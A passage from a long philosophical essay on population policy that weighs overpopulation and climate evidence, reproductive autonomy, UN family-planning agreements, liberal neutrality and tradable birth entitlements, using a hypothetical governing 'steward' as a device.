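### Forecasts and the present population

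The projection Conly relied on is out of date. The UN now expects a billion fewer people in 2100 than it did in 2015, and even that forecast may be too high. If harm becomes devastating only at some level above 10 billion people, the world may never reach it.

Conly could reply that 8 billion people is already too many, as Philip Cafaro argues in The Journal of Population and Sustainability (2026). He calls the world overpopulated if people are degrading ecosystems in ways that could seriously harm present or future generations, or are displacing other species so thoroughly that they threaten a mass extinction. On his definition, population size must also contribute to the damage, and a smaller population must make people significantly more likely to avoid it.

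By this definition a population can be too large even when it has stopped growing. Cafaro also points out that the world still adds about 70 million people a year, as many as in the 1960s, because the growth rate has fallen but the population is much larger. He reports that monitored populations of wild vertebrates have declined by 69% in fifty years, and that humanity has crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", estimated limits on how much pressure the Earth's systems can safely take. One study he discusses found that current farming practices could feed only 3.4 billion people without crossing four of those boundaries.

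The same study found that reformed farming could feed 10.2 billion people. Cafaro thinks it reckless to count on reforms that would require moving farmland, wasting less food and eating less meat worldwide. That is a fair warning, but by his definition the world is overpopulated if having fewer people would significantly help, even if another remedy would help much more and sooner. Someone could accept that the world is overpopulated in this sense and still think birth limits are the wrong response. Cafaro himself proposes mild measures, namely universal access to contraception and government encouragement for couples to stop at one or two children.

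### Why fewer births do little for the climate

*The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) argues that births affect population too slowly to matter much for global warming. About three quarters of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 have already been born. If births fell by 10% today, the population in 2050 would be only 2.5% smaller, and most of the missing people would have been children, who emit little.

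The main evidence is a simulation in *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025), which extends a standard model of the climate and the economy to compare two futures. In the first, the world's population peaks and then shrinks, while in the second, every country with low fertility returns immediately to replacement and stays there. The second future has 17% more people in 2100 and billions more in 2200, but it is less than 0.1°C warmer in 2200. Even in a worst case with about six degrees of warming, the difference is about a third of a degree.

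However, this compares slow decline with stability, and Conly proposes something much more drastic. *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem* (2026) includes a toy population in which everyone has children at 25 and dies at about 80. One generation of one-child families eventually halves it. Calculating from the same assumptions gives a population only about 16% smaller after 26 years and, if the rule continues, an average decline of about 1% a year over the first fifty years.

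A simple formula from Budolfson and colleagues gives a rough idea of what that would do for the climate. If population grows at rate *g* and emissions per person fall at rate *d*, then

all future emissions = current annual emissions ÷ (*d* − *g*).

Past emissions equal about fifty years of emissions at the current rate, and they stay in the total whatever happens to births.

| Population change per year | Fall in emissions per person per year | Future emissions (years at current rate) | Past and future together |
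|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2% (slow decline) | 1.8% | 50 | 100 |
| 0% (stability) | 1.8% | 56 | 106 |
| −1% (one-child rule) | 1.8% | 36 | 86 |
| −0.2% (slow decline) | 2.6% | 36 | 86 |

Budolfson and colleagues associate the first row with peak warming of 2.5 to 3°C. Since warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, a one-child rule obeyed worldwide from today might avoid about 0.4°C. The actual figure would be lower, because the population is still growing and some people would pay the fine. That is still a real benefit, and larger than one would expect from Kuruc's essay. But cutting emissions per person by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would avoid as much warming without forbidding anyone a child.

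Cafaro cites a much more favourable estimate from 2012, which found that following the UN's low population path instead of its central one could provide 40% of the emissions cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C this century. Some of the disagreement probably comes from confusing annual emissions with the accumulated total. Budolfson and colleagues make this point about a similar finding, that lower fertility could reduce annual emissions in 2100 by 35%. A 35% cut would be small in absolute terms if annual emissions were already low by then.

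Cafaro also replies that no climate policy is quick, and that governments are not choosing the faster ones. That is a good reason to fund contraception, which people want anyway, but a weaker reason to fine parents, since a government willing to do that could tax carbon instead.

The objection about timing is weaker against Cafaro's concern for other species, because technology may end carbon emissions but people will always need land for food. His best example is Europe, where the rural population has fallen by 20% since 1960 and large predators have returned to abandoned farmland. But Europe also protects those predators by law, so fewer farmers may not be the main cause. Kuruc stresses the importance of rules and notes that tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction.

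Both sides have sponsors with an interest in the answer. Population Matters, a charity that campaigns about population, supports the journal that published Cafaro. The Musk Foundation, whose founder has often warned about falling birth rates, helped fund the simulation.

### Scarce resources and shared ideas

A larger population also has to divide land, minerals and fresh water among more people. But it has more people to think of inventions, and everyone can use an invention at once. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate the size of both effects. They compare worlds whose populations settle at different sizes, holding capital per worker fixed:

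For each 1% increase in population, the percentage change in income per person equals the effect of ideas minus natural resources' share of income. The effect of ideas is about 0.3 and the resource share is about 0.03, so income per person rises by about 0.27%.

The share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources indicates how scarce those resources are. If farmland were so scarce that people were close to starving, they would spend nearly everything on food, and most of that money would go to landowners. The owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of the world's income, and that share has shown no trend over the past fifty years, although the population doubled. On these estimates, having more resources per person would eventually make a world of 4 billion about 2% richer per person than a world of 8 billion, but having fewer ideas would make it about 19% poorer.

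The result would reverse only if resources' share of income rose about tenfold. Suppose the world had to halve its use of natural resources relative to labour and capital to live sustainably. Eden and Kuruc calculate that the share would rise that much only if machines and skill were much poorer substitutes for the lost resources than the past half century suggests. They don't extend the result to populations far larger than today's.

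However, income shares may not reflect the loss of a stable climate or of insects that pollinate crops until that loss is severe, because nobody collects rent on these things. Eden and Kuruc do consider such benefits, but they assume that societies will manage nature sustainably whatever the size of their population, which Cafaro denies. Eden and Kuruc's estimate is therefore good evidence against the fear of running out of materials, but weak evidence about ecological collapse.

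The benefit from ideas might also disappear in the steward's world, because it depends on people doing the inventing. If AI did nearly all research, an extra person would add few ideas but would still need a share of the land. A larger population could then make people slightly poorer. If the population were 10% larger, each person would be about 0.3% poorer.

The economic effects also change over time. Children cost money before they earn any, so fewer births raise income per person at first but later leave too few workers relative to old people. In the toy population above, this shortage is worst about 65 years after the one-child period begins. A steward that judged the policy on its first two decades would think it a success.

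### Where the argument would apply

Conly's argument justifies fines only if additional births would cause serious harm soon enough for a limit to prevent it. It also requires that people would not soon have fewer children anyway, and that no less intrusive measure, such as a carbon tax or a fishing quota, would prevent the same harm. The fines must also reduce births. Conly points out that births fall in recessions, but Singapore's expensive incentives have not stopped the decline in its birth rate, so fines might have to be very large to change many decisions.

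The Earth does not meet these conditions now, because births are falling without fines and cleaner technology can do more for the climate in less time. An island with failing wells might meet them if it could not afford desalination and its people had nowhere else to go. The whole world might too, if rapid population growth returned and technology stopped keeping up with it.

The harm from another birth is clearest in a closed space settlement that is already full. Each birth brings everyone measurably closer to suffocation, and the residents can't offset this by using less oxygen. Even there, a limit of one child per couple would be stricter than necessary, since two would keep the population steady.

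The settlement also shows a problem with relying on fines. Conly can tolerate some people paying the fine and having the child because environmental damage on Earth mostly builds up gradually. In the settlement, the air runs out at a fixed number of people, so a few rich families who pay the fine could kill everyone. Under Conly's own trespass analogy, the steward may not use force on their bodies to stop them. It would have to spend the fines on more air or move people out.

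## The case for reproductive autonomy

Reproductive autonomy, the claim to decide for oneself whether, when and how often to have children, combines at least five claims, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Conly, for example, denies that anyone has a right to a second child, but she would not let a government sterilize people to prevent one. Many of her opponents also reject forced sterilization but believe people do have a right to a second child.

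| Claim | A policy that would violate it | How firmly defenders hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may force a person to bear a child | A ban on contraception and abortion | Near-absolute before conception, but people disagree about abortion |
| Nobody may sterilize people or make them abort | Compulsory surgery | Near-absolute |
| Everyone may have a first child | A parenting licence that some people cannot get | Very strong |
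| People may have more children | A fine on third births | Strong, but serious harm to others can outweigh it |
| People may call on others for help | Closing public family-planning clinics | Disputed, above all for fertility treatment |

The main defenders of reproductive autonomy hold that people have a near-absolute claim to it, which no population target can justify violating. The legal scholar John Robertson, whose *Children of Choice* (1994) is the best-known philosophical defence, instead presumes that people may have or avoid children as they choose. He lets a government overrule them only if it can show that they would do substantial harm to others.

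*Free to Decide* explains that Robertson takes reproductive autonomy to mean only freedom from government restriction, not a right to receive help. It argues that vulnerable groups also have a right to assisted reproduction, such as in-vitro fertilization. A steward that never interfered with anyone would meet Robertson's standard even if half the women in a country lived too far from a clinic to get contraception.

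### The body

Forced pregnancy and forced surgery both use a person's body for other people's purposes. Most legal systems do not force anyone to give a pint of blood to save a dying stranger, although the donor would recover within weeks. Pregnancy lasts nine months and sometimes kills. If saving a life does not justify taking the blood, improving a pension system's finances can hardly justify forcing a woman to have a baby. Opponents of abortion reply that a fetus is not a stranger and that ending its life differs from declining to help, but this reply does not justify a ban on contraception.

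Earl (2021), in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*, argues that people generally have no distinctive moral right to procreate or not as they choose. If he is correct, reproductive choices are protected only by broader rights, such as the right to bodily integrity. Those rights seem to allow a steward to impose financial penalties on third births, so anyone who thinks such penalties are wrong needs another argument. The same rights would also allow a steward to raise the number of births by using donated eggs and sperm with artificial wombs, if such wombs existed.

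### Parenthood in a person's life

Robertson argues that control over whether one reproduces is "central to personal identity, to dignity, and to the meaning of one's life". A child changes where its parents live, how they work and whom they love, usually for the rest of their lives. Childlessness can affect someone who wanted children just as deeply. The argument therefore applies equally whether the steward's goal is more births or fewer.

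Humanum Review, a Catholic journal that quotes this passage, objects that Robertson values control over reproduction and finds no inherent meaning in motherhood or childhood. That may be a gap in his account of family life, but it matters less in an argument about what rulers may do, because a woman needs protection from a steward that disagrees with her whether she thinks motherhood is sacred or dreads it.

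How far the argument extends beyond the first child is less clear. Conly thinks one child is enough to make someone a parent. Robertson's defenders can answer that people plan families of a certain size, and that a second child is a different person whom the parents would have loved, so parents denied a second child still lose something. But the loss probably shrinks as the family grows, which would make the argument weaker for a ninth child than for a second.

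### Who bears the burden of a birth policy

Women carry every pregnancy and do most of the childcare, so any policy on births mainly affects them. The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (CEDAW, 1979) states in its preamble that women's role in procreation "should not be a basis for discrimination". Rulers who want more births have an incentive to ignore this principle, because women with fewer alternatives tend to have more children. The United Nations Population Fund's report *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025) describes an Iranian law that bans free or subsidized contraception and offers marriage loans to encourage earlier marriage. It also cites American academics who want to end education subsidies in order to raise fertility.

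Partners and relatives, as well as governments, take reproductive decisions away from women. In UNFPA data from 69 countries, 11% of women could not make decisions about contraception, either alone or jointly with a partner, and 24% could not refuse sex. Anita Devi, a 42-year-old farmer's wife in the Indian state of Bihar, told UNFPA that she had wanted one or two children but had six. Her husband opposed contraception, and he and his mother wanted a son. A steward that only prevented state interference would do little for her.

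Another argument for reproductive autonomy is that some rulers want certain groups to grow and others to shrink. UNFPA notes that officials have used contraception programmes to reduce births among people they considered "less desirable". Namibia's High Court found that a state hospital had unlawfully coerced women with HIV into sterilization while they were giving birth.

Governments also change their minds about whether birth rates should rise or fall. In 1986 the governments of China, Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Türkiye told the UN that they wanted lower fertility, and by 2015 all five wanted to raise it. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used to bar people with more than two children from standing for office. It repealed the law in 2024 and then considered barring people with fewer than two. If officials sterilize a woman to meet a target, she may never be able to have another child,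 even if politicians reverse the target within a year.

An impartial steward would not single out a group, but its rules could still determine which groups grow. For example, a cap of two children would stop the growth of the Amish but would not affect most of their neighbours' plans.

### Whether the right depends on being ready to rear the child

In "Begetting, Bearing, and Rearing" (1979), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people have a right to have a child only if they have, or are making, a feasible plan to bring it up adequately themselves or find willing others to do so. She does not think the choice to have a child can be defended merely as self-expression, because it creates a third person who had no say.

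O'Neill and Robertson disagree most clearly about a couple who would neglect their baby and have nobody else to raise it. O'Neill would say that they have no right to conceive. Robertson starts from the presumption that they may, and he doubts that being born harms the child, because its only alternative was never to exist and even a hard life can be worth living. He could still accept the state removing the baby from its parents.

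*When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* offers a reason to side with O'Neill. It proposes a principle of parental responsibility under which having a child in extremely bad conditions may be unfair to the child even if the child is not, strictly speaking, harmed. This fits how people usually judge parents. Someone who plans to abandon a baby does wrong even if the child is later glad to be alive.

O'Neill's condition gives little support to birth limits, because it concerns how well children are cared for, not how many a couple have. A couple who bring up eight children well meet it. The condition could support licences for parents, but the state does not always have a right to stop people from doing what they have no right to do. Licensing would also require somebody to judge whose plans were feasible, and officials might reject couples whose only problem was a lack of money. A steward could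 make those couples' plans feasible by paying for childcare.

### What governments have agreed to

At a conference in Tehran, delegates from more than 80 states adopted the United Nations' *Proclamation of Teheran* (1968). Paragraph 16 gives parents a basic human right to determine "freely and responsibly" how many children they have and how far apart. According to UNFPA's *International Conference on Human Rights*, no earlier global agreement had affirmed such a right. The delegates also passed Resolution XVIII, which extends this right to couples and adds a right to education and information.

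The words "parents" and "couples" don't clearly cover a single woman, or a wife whose husband disagrees with her. In 1975, a UN women's conference in Mexico City extended the right to every individual and added the right to have no children, according to the historian Roman Birke's *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*.

The CEDAW treaty binds the states that have ratified it. Article 16(1)(e) requires them to ensure that men and women have the same rights to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when, and to have the information, education and means to exercise these rights. Articles 10(h), 12 and 14(2)(b) also cover family-planning advice and services, including for rural women.

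Read literally, Article 16 of CEDAW guarantees women the same rights as men, so a state that limited the rights of both equally might claim to comply. China ratified the treaty in 1980, just as it was introducing its one-child policy. The committee that monitors the treaty has since gone further, saying that neither a partner nor a government may limit the decision whether to have children.

Governments went further in the Programme of Action they adopted at a 1994 population conference in Cairo, published in the United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1995). Principle 8 gives the right to "all couples and individuals". Paragraph 7.3 adds that they may make decisions about reproduction free of discrimination, coercion and violence, and paragraph 7.12 rules out any form of coercion in family planning.

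The Cairo programme is not a treaty, and it leaves each country to carry it out consistently with its own laws. It only partly protects the claim not to bear a child. Paragraph 7.2 covers methods of regulating fertility "which are not against the law", so a government could ban abortion without departing from the programme.

### "Freely and responsibly"

All these texts contain the words "freely and responsibly", which both sides quote. Birke traces the human right to family planning to people who wanted fewer births. In the 1960s private organizations, including the Population Council, founded by John D. Rockefeller III, used the language of human rights to win support for population control. Ten states that had signed a declaration of Rockefeller's introduced Resolution XVIII, which also says that rapid population growth impairs human rights.

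People soon used the new right for opposite purposes. Irish campaigners cited the resolution when they demanded legal contraception. Indira Gandhi, defending forced sterilization in India, argued that some personal rights must wait "for the human rights of the nation". In 1974 the UN held a symposium in Amsterdam to settle whether communities could limit how many children people had, but the participants failed to agree.

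The phrase could mean that people have a right only to responsible choices, but that would hand the decision to whoever defines responsibility. A steward could calculate the responsible number of children for each family, enforce it, and claim to have respected everyone's rights. The phrase could also mean that people have the right to choose and a moral duty to choose well, a duty that others may urge on them but not enforce. Free speech works similarly, since speakers ought to be fair but governments may not punish every unfair remark.

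The governments at Cairo came close to the second reading. In paragraph 7.3 they asked people to consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities towards the community. But they ruled out coercion and said they were confident that informed people "can and will act responsibly". *The human right to family planning* likewise concludes that none of the international agreements allows compulsion.

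Conly's fines go against Cairo's advice but don't clearly break its ban on coercion. Paragraph 7.12 discusses incentives and disincentives separately from coercion and concludes that most have had little effect on fertility. Paragraph 7.22 only encourages governments to rely mainly on education and voluntary measures instead. Critics of Cairo still appeal to responsibility. Population Balance quotes the clause about duties to the community while complaining that the conference turned away from reducing population.

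### How often people miss the family size they want

For its 2025 report, UNFPA worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey 14,256 adults online in 14 countries that together have 37% of the world's population. They asked adults of reproductive age whether they expected to have their ideal number of children, and people aged 50 and over whether they had done so.

| | Fewer than ideal | Ideal number | More than ideal | Did not know or say |
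|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive age (expected) | 11% | 37% | 7% | 45% |
| 50 and over (actual) | 31% | 38% | 12% | 19% |

Of the adults who gave an answer, a third of the younger group expected to miss their ideal family size, and more than half of the older group had missed it. The older group's answers are probably better evidence because they concern actual families, although people may adjust their ideals in hindsight.

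The same person can have trouble both avoiding pregnancy and having a wanted child. About 32% of respondents said that they or their partner had had an unintended pregnancy, and 23% had at some time wanted a child but felt unable to have one. Almost 13% reported both.

UNFPA's survey of 14 countries cannot establish the claim in its announcement that one in five people "globally" expect not to have the number of children they want (UNFPA, 2025). In Indonesia, Morocco, Nigeria and Thailand the samples represent only internet users, and in Morocco only married people could take part.

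Most of the reasons people gave for having fewer children than they wanted were not violations of rights. Money was the most common, at 39%, followed by job insecurity at 21% and housing at 19%, while 14% cited the lack of a suitable partner. Only 5% reported pressure or force from doctors or health workers, though 14% did in India. The survey therefore supports people's claim to help much more than it shows governments interfering. Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* criticizes news stories for concentrating on people with too few children and neglecting more serious abuses described in the same report, such as child marriage.

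In every country the survey covered, the most common ideal was two children, so Conly's limit of one would upset the plans of a great many people, far more than a limit of four would.

### When free choices use up what later parents need

Reproductive autonomy is hardest to defend when each choice is harmless but all of them together leave the next generation much less free to choose. Suppose an island's wells can support 10,500 people. Three generations of 3,000 live there, and each of the 1,500 young couples has three children. Once the oldest generation has died, the 4,500 births bring the population to 10,500. When those children have grown up and their grandparents have died, their 2,250 couples have room for only 3,000 births, or about 1.3 per couple.

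The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that adults owe their children enough resources to rear children of their own and to leave the same opportunity to indefinitely many later generations. They owe this to children who are already alive, so the duty does not depend on the rights of people who don't yet exist. It limits the right to consume as well as the right to procreate. On the island, leaving enough would have meant about 3,500 births per generation, or 2.3 per couple at first and two after that.

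The Cairo population conference answered that informed people will act responsibly. Its evidence was the success of family-planning programmes, which shows that many people choose smaller families when they can. It doesn't show that they will keep the population to a number the wells can support. Couples in Singapore, who average 0.87 children, aren't aiming at a national total, and neither are islanders who average three.

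Robertson's presumption gives defenders a better answer. A substantial harm overrides the claim to a third child if the islanders cannot prevent it by using less water or building a desalination plant. It does not override the claims about the body, so a steward could tax third births but could not operate on anyone. Because those claims are only "near-absolute", they allow an exception if everyone would otherwise die and moving people away or shipping in water had also proved impossible.

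The same reasoning permits less constraint when free choices produce too few children to keep the wells running. With reliable contraception, people can avoid a tax on third births by not conceiving. They can avoid a tax on childlessness only by having or adopting a child, which for most women means pregnancy. The tax would put the most pressure on the women least able to pay it, and a large enough tax would come close to forcing them to bear children. A steward that respected the claim against forced childbearing would have to raise births mainly by offering help, and accept the result if too few people took it up.

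## Liberal neutrality and fair shares of the right to have children

Liberal neutrality limits the reasons a ruler may act on, even when a measure forces nobody, whereas reproductive autonomy limits what a ruler may do to people. If a steward pays grants to parents because it thinks parenthood is the best kind of life, everyone is free to refuse the money, but the steward has still taken sides in a dispute about how to live. *Liberal neutrality on the good* explains that supporters of neutrality see it as religious toleration extended to every disputed view of what makes life worthwhile.

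### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

A policy has a neutral justification if its defenders need not claim that one way of life is better than another. It has a neutral effect if it leaves every way of life as easy to follow as before. A water tax costs gardeners more than chess players, so its effect is not neutral. But the tax is meant to conserve water, and that justification is neutral because it doesn't assume chess is better than gardening. Almost every law helps some ways of life more than others, so defenders of neutrality usually require only a neutral justification. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, thinks they dismiss neutrality of effect too quickly.

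Ronald Dworkin held that political decisions should, as far as possible, not depend on any view of what gives value to life. John Rawls looked for principles that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) says that politics can still draw on some ideas of the good. A government may supply what he called primary goods, such as income and basic liberties, which people want whatever else they want.

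Charles Larmore bases neutrality on respect. People can think and act for reasons, so a state that coerces them owes them a justification that makes sense to them as well as to their rulers. Each side must therefore set aside its disputed beliefs and argue from common ground. Larmore also wants the defence of a neutral rule to be neutral, and *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes his criticism of John Stuart Mill on this point. Mill's principle leaves people free to live as they like, but Mill defended it by praising individuality, which many people don't prize. Robertson's appeal to the meaning of a life has the same weakness, since some couples think children should be accepted as they come. A neutral defence would start from the fact that people differ deeply about having children and the principle that nobody should have to live by someone else's view of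 it.

Perfectionists, who think a state may promote good ways of life even when citizens disagree about them, object that no government can avoid judging what is good. If they mean only that every policy favours someone, neutrality of justification already answers them. The objection is harder to answer if they mean that a ruler cannot tell harms from benefits without some view of the good. Defenders of neutrality can reply that everyone counts thirst and disease as harms. That reply works when a well is running dry, but it doesn't work for crowding, because some people hate it and others enjoy it enough to move to cities.

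The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists also have an account of respect. On this account, a state that favours a sound ideal and tells citizens its real reasons treats them as people who can think and change their minds. This is less reassuring when the ruler is a steward that can out-argue everyone, because reasons are worth little to people who cannot check them.

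### Six reasons for changing the birth rate

A steward could have any of these reasons for raising or lowering births:

| Reason | Is it neutral? |
|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Yes, if everyone would count it as harm |
| Fair division of scarce resources | Yes, on the usual view that justice is exempt |
| The worth of parenthood | No |
| The value of wilderness for its own sake | No, unless nearly everyone shares it |
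| National survival | Disputed |
| The value of extra happy lives | Disputed, but probably not |

The exemption for justice is open to challenge, since people disagree about fair shares as much as about good lives. The best defence is that, in practice, a ruler has to divide water and land somehow but can manage without an official opinion on parenthood. A steward therefore could not discourage births because it believed childless people live better, or encourage them because it believed parents do.

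Some people believe that forests and wolves would have value even if no human had ever existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this view as a form of perfectionism. A neutral steward therefore could not limit births simply to let wolves return to empty farmland, though it could do so to save insects that pollinate crops. Cafaro's case for a smaller population uses both kinds of reason, so a neutral steward could accept only part of it. It could accept more if animals counted as third parties who can be harmed, which depends on who has claims of justice.

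A looser version of neutrality lets the state promote whatever its citizens broadly agree is good. Under this version, islanders who all treasured their forest could limit births to protect it. But the same rule would let a state promote a religion that most of its people followed, which neutrality is meant to prevent.

"National survival" covers several aims. Keeping enough workers to fund pensions and staff hospitals is a neutral aim. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) also mentions the aim of staying numerous enough to support an endangered cultural identity. The last speakers of a language lose something concrete when they have nobody left to talk to, but their grandchildren may prefer a more widely spoken language and feel no loss.

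A state can pursue a neutral aim by partisan means. Suppose the steward finds that members of one church average five children, and it subsidises that church to rescue the pension system. Its aim is neutral, since everyone wants a pension, but the subsidy favours one religion. Some defenders of neutrality have therefore added a second condition, that a state may not deliberately promote one way of life over others, even to achieve a neutral end.

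### Theories of population value

The value of extra happy lives is the hardest case for liberal neutrality. On the total view, adding a happy person makes the world better, other things equal, while on rival theories it does not, or does so only under certain conditions. A ruler who relied on the total view to justify raising births would be acting on a philosophical claim that many thoughtful people reject. Rawls and his followers exclude such claims, along with disputed views of the good life, from public justification.

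A supporter of the total view could answer that it ranks outcomes, as a theory of justice does, without prescribing how anyone should live. But justice concerns what people can claim from each other, and a person who never exists has no claim that anyone could fail to meet. De la Croix and Gosseries raise a related puzzle about optimal population. The question of whom it is optimal for has no stable answer, because the policy determines who will exist. They leave the puzzle aside and assume that a government has a target.

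If a neutral steward gives no weight to extra lives, it will often act just as it would if it thought they had no value. It can still be neutral, just as a government can fund no churches without being committed to atheism. But if the total view is true, neutrality could deprive the world of an enormous amount of happiness. Accepting that loss seems right where the alternative is to pressure people into having children for the sake of a theory they have good reason to doubt.

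No government leaves births alone, even if doing so sounds neutral. Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, points out that parental leave and free schools affect how many children people have, although their usual justifications are equality between women and men and equal opportunity for children. Abolishing them would also affect births. A steward that sets everyone's income would be even less able to avoid influencing births. The closest it can get to neutrality is to set no target for births and give neutral reasons for its other policies.

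### Who should pay for children

A steward that relies on fairness must define a fair share when families differ in size. Suppose two couples own ten hectares each, and one couple has one child while the other has four. If children inherit only from their parents, the only child gets ten hectares and each of the four gets two and a half, although none of them chose their siblings. If all the land is divided equally, each child gets four hectares, and the only child loses six because the neighbours had more children. Philosophers call this kind of loss the cost of added members and distinguish it from the cost of care, such as food and schooling.

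Some egalitarians think parents should bear all these costs because they chose to have children. Vallentyne (2002) argues in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* that parents owe it to other people to ensure that their children don't leave those people with less than equality entitles them to. On this view, the parents of four would have to buy more land or compensate the neighbours' child.

Paula Casal and Andrew Williams take the milder position that people without children may sometimes share the costs, but that justice does not require it. The usual argument for requiring it is the principle of fair play, under which anyone who benefits from a joint effort owes a share of the work. Casal and Williams doubt that parents and non-parents are engaged in a joint effort, since parents have children for their own reasons and other people happen to gain. Robert Nozick made the general point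 with the example of neighbours who take turns running a local radio station. He argued that someone who never asked for the broadcasts does not owe a day's work just for enjoying them.

In *Children as Public Goods?*, Olsaretti (2013) replies that parents' contribution reaches everyone else by design, not merely as a spillover. The state taxes the grown children and spends the money on all citizens, including pensioners who never had a child, so she calls children "socialised goods." She argues that if the law makes everyone share the benefits of children, people without children should share the costs. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti note in *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?* that this argument is neutral because people who see no value in parenthood still gain from a larger tax base.

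But children also grow up to use public services. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* argues that parents may give the welfare system no net benefit. If someone pays 500,000 in tax over a lifetime and receives 520,000 in schooling, health care and pensions, their parents have added 20,000 to other taxpayers' costs. *Children as public goods*, a later article with almost the same title as Olsaretti's, adds that non-parents need to pay only the costs necessary to produce the benefit.

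The dispute is partly about facts that vary from place to place. An extra worker probably helps the neighbours in an ageing country with plenty of water and harms them on an island with failing wells. Countries can also get workers from abroad. Australia had about 254,000 births in 1996, and in 2014, when those children turned 18, it admitted about 125,000 skilled migrants. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti accept that migration weakens the case for paying people to have more children, but they think parents already raising children still deserve help as a matter of fairness. A steward responsible for the whole world could not use migration to increase the total number of workers.

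Even where extra people do harm, it isn't obvious that their parents should be charged for all of it. Olsaretti (2025), in *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, considers the idea that everyone has a fair carbon budget and that parents exceed theirs by creating another emitter. She rejects this for at least a certain number of children, because each child has a budget too. Her argument leaves room to charge parents of very large families, but it is hard to reconcile with Conly's view that no one has a right to more than one child. Full charges would also be unfair in an unequal society. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, finds it unacceptable to charge parents in full if they have had less than a fair share themselves.

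### Tradable birth entitlements

Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, argue that everyone must be able to exercise a right to procreate together. Since no population can stay above replacement fertility forever, an unlimited right fails this condition once later generations are included. One response is to give everyone an equal share of the births the population can sustain and let people trade their shares.

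The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable rights to have children in 1964. Each girl would receive certificates for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population stable. The certificates would come in tenths, which he called "deci-children", and a woman who collected ten could have one child. Those who wanted large families would buy from those who wanted small ones or none. Boulding was serious, though he admitted that the idea mostly made people laugh.

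Suppose that 100 couples would have 230 children if left alone, and the target is 200. Thirty couples want one child, forty want two and thirty want four. Each couple gets two entitlements. The couples who want one child have 30 to spare, but those who want four need 60 more, so the price rises. At a price of 10,000, each couple who wanted four decides to have three and buys one of the 30 spare entitlements. Total births are then 30 + 80 + 90 = 200.

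de la Croix and Gosseries, who published a revised version of their paper in 2009, add a second instrument for cases in which births must rise. A couple earns an exemption for each child above two, and a couple with fewer than two must buy one for each missing child by the age of menopause. Suppose now that the 100 couples would have only 160 children, because fifty want one, forty want two and ten want three. The fifty need 50 exemptions and the ten have only 10 to sell. If the price reaches 20,000, twenty couples might have a second child and another twenty a third. That leaves 30 couples with one child, 40 with two and 30 with three, or 200 births again.

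| Children per couple | Couples (in both cases) | When births must fall | When births must rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Each receives 10,000 | Each pays 20,000 |
| 2 | 40 | No payment | No payment |
| 3 | 30 | Each pays 10,000 | Each receives 20,000 |

The government collects nothing, because couples pay each other. In the first case, even couples with two children gave up the 10,000 they could have earned by selling instead of having the second. Unlike Conly's fines, which set the price and leave the number of births uncertain, trading sets the number and leaves the price uncertain. That would suit a space settlement with air for a fixed number of people, as long as everyone obeyed.

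Some people will have children without an entitlement, and those children still have to be fed. De la Croix and Gosseries assume fines large enough to deter everyone, and say that these must not fall on the child. The sociologist David Heer suggested that the government buy an entitlement on the market for every unlicensed birth, which keeps to the target but makes taxpayers pay for the entitlement the parents lacked. He also wanted to replace the entitlement of a mother whose child died before 18, and to let people lend their entitlements to the state for interest until they were 35. Lending is safer than letting an indebted 19-year-old sell her only chance of a legal child, although a steward could also make the first entitlement impossible to sell.

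Exemptions conflict more directly with reproductive autonomy. In the second case, a childless couple would owe 40,000 whether they wanted no children or could not have any. De la Croix and Gosseries suggest insurance against infertility, but this doesn't help a woman who is fertile, poor and unwilling to be pregnant. For her, the scheme works like the tax on childlessness discussed above.

### Poverty

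Boulding expected trading to reduce inequality, since the rich would spend their money on children and the poor would get richer by selling. De la Croix and Gosseries find that this depends on the price. In their model, as in most countries, poorer people start out with more children. If entitlements are cheap, the poor still have larger families than the rich and have to buy extra entitlements, so money flows to the rich. If entitlements are expensive enough, the poor end up with smaller families than the rich, and money flows to the poor. Exemptions always send money to the poor in the model, because the poor are the ones who have children above the target.

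They then applied the model to 158 countries, treating each as a single trader. The average was 1.38 surviving children per adult, or about 2.8 per couple. With a target of 2.4 children per couple, the price was 21 in the model's units, and poor countries paid rich ones. With a target of 2, the price rose to 56, above the 45 at which the flow of money reverses, and rich countries paid poor ones. Giving more entitlements to countries with high birth rates raised the poor countries' gains by half.

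A gentle limit can therefore treat the poor worse financially than a drastic one. De la Croix and Gosseries worry about this because gentle limits are easier to pass into law. A steward that needed no votes could choose the drastic limit, but the poor would then receive money because they could no longer afford to keep their entitlements. The model measures equality by income gaps, so when a poor woman sells her right to a third child, the sale counts as a gain for equality even if she regrets it. The model also compares averages, which hide cases such as a poor couple with no children who must buy two exemptions.

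When the scheme pays people to have more children, parents in the model spend less on educating each one. The scheme may therefore make today's poor richer but their children less skilled, unless the state pays for more of the children's schooling.

### Religious communities

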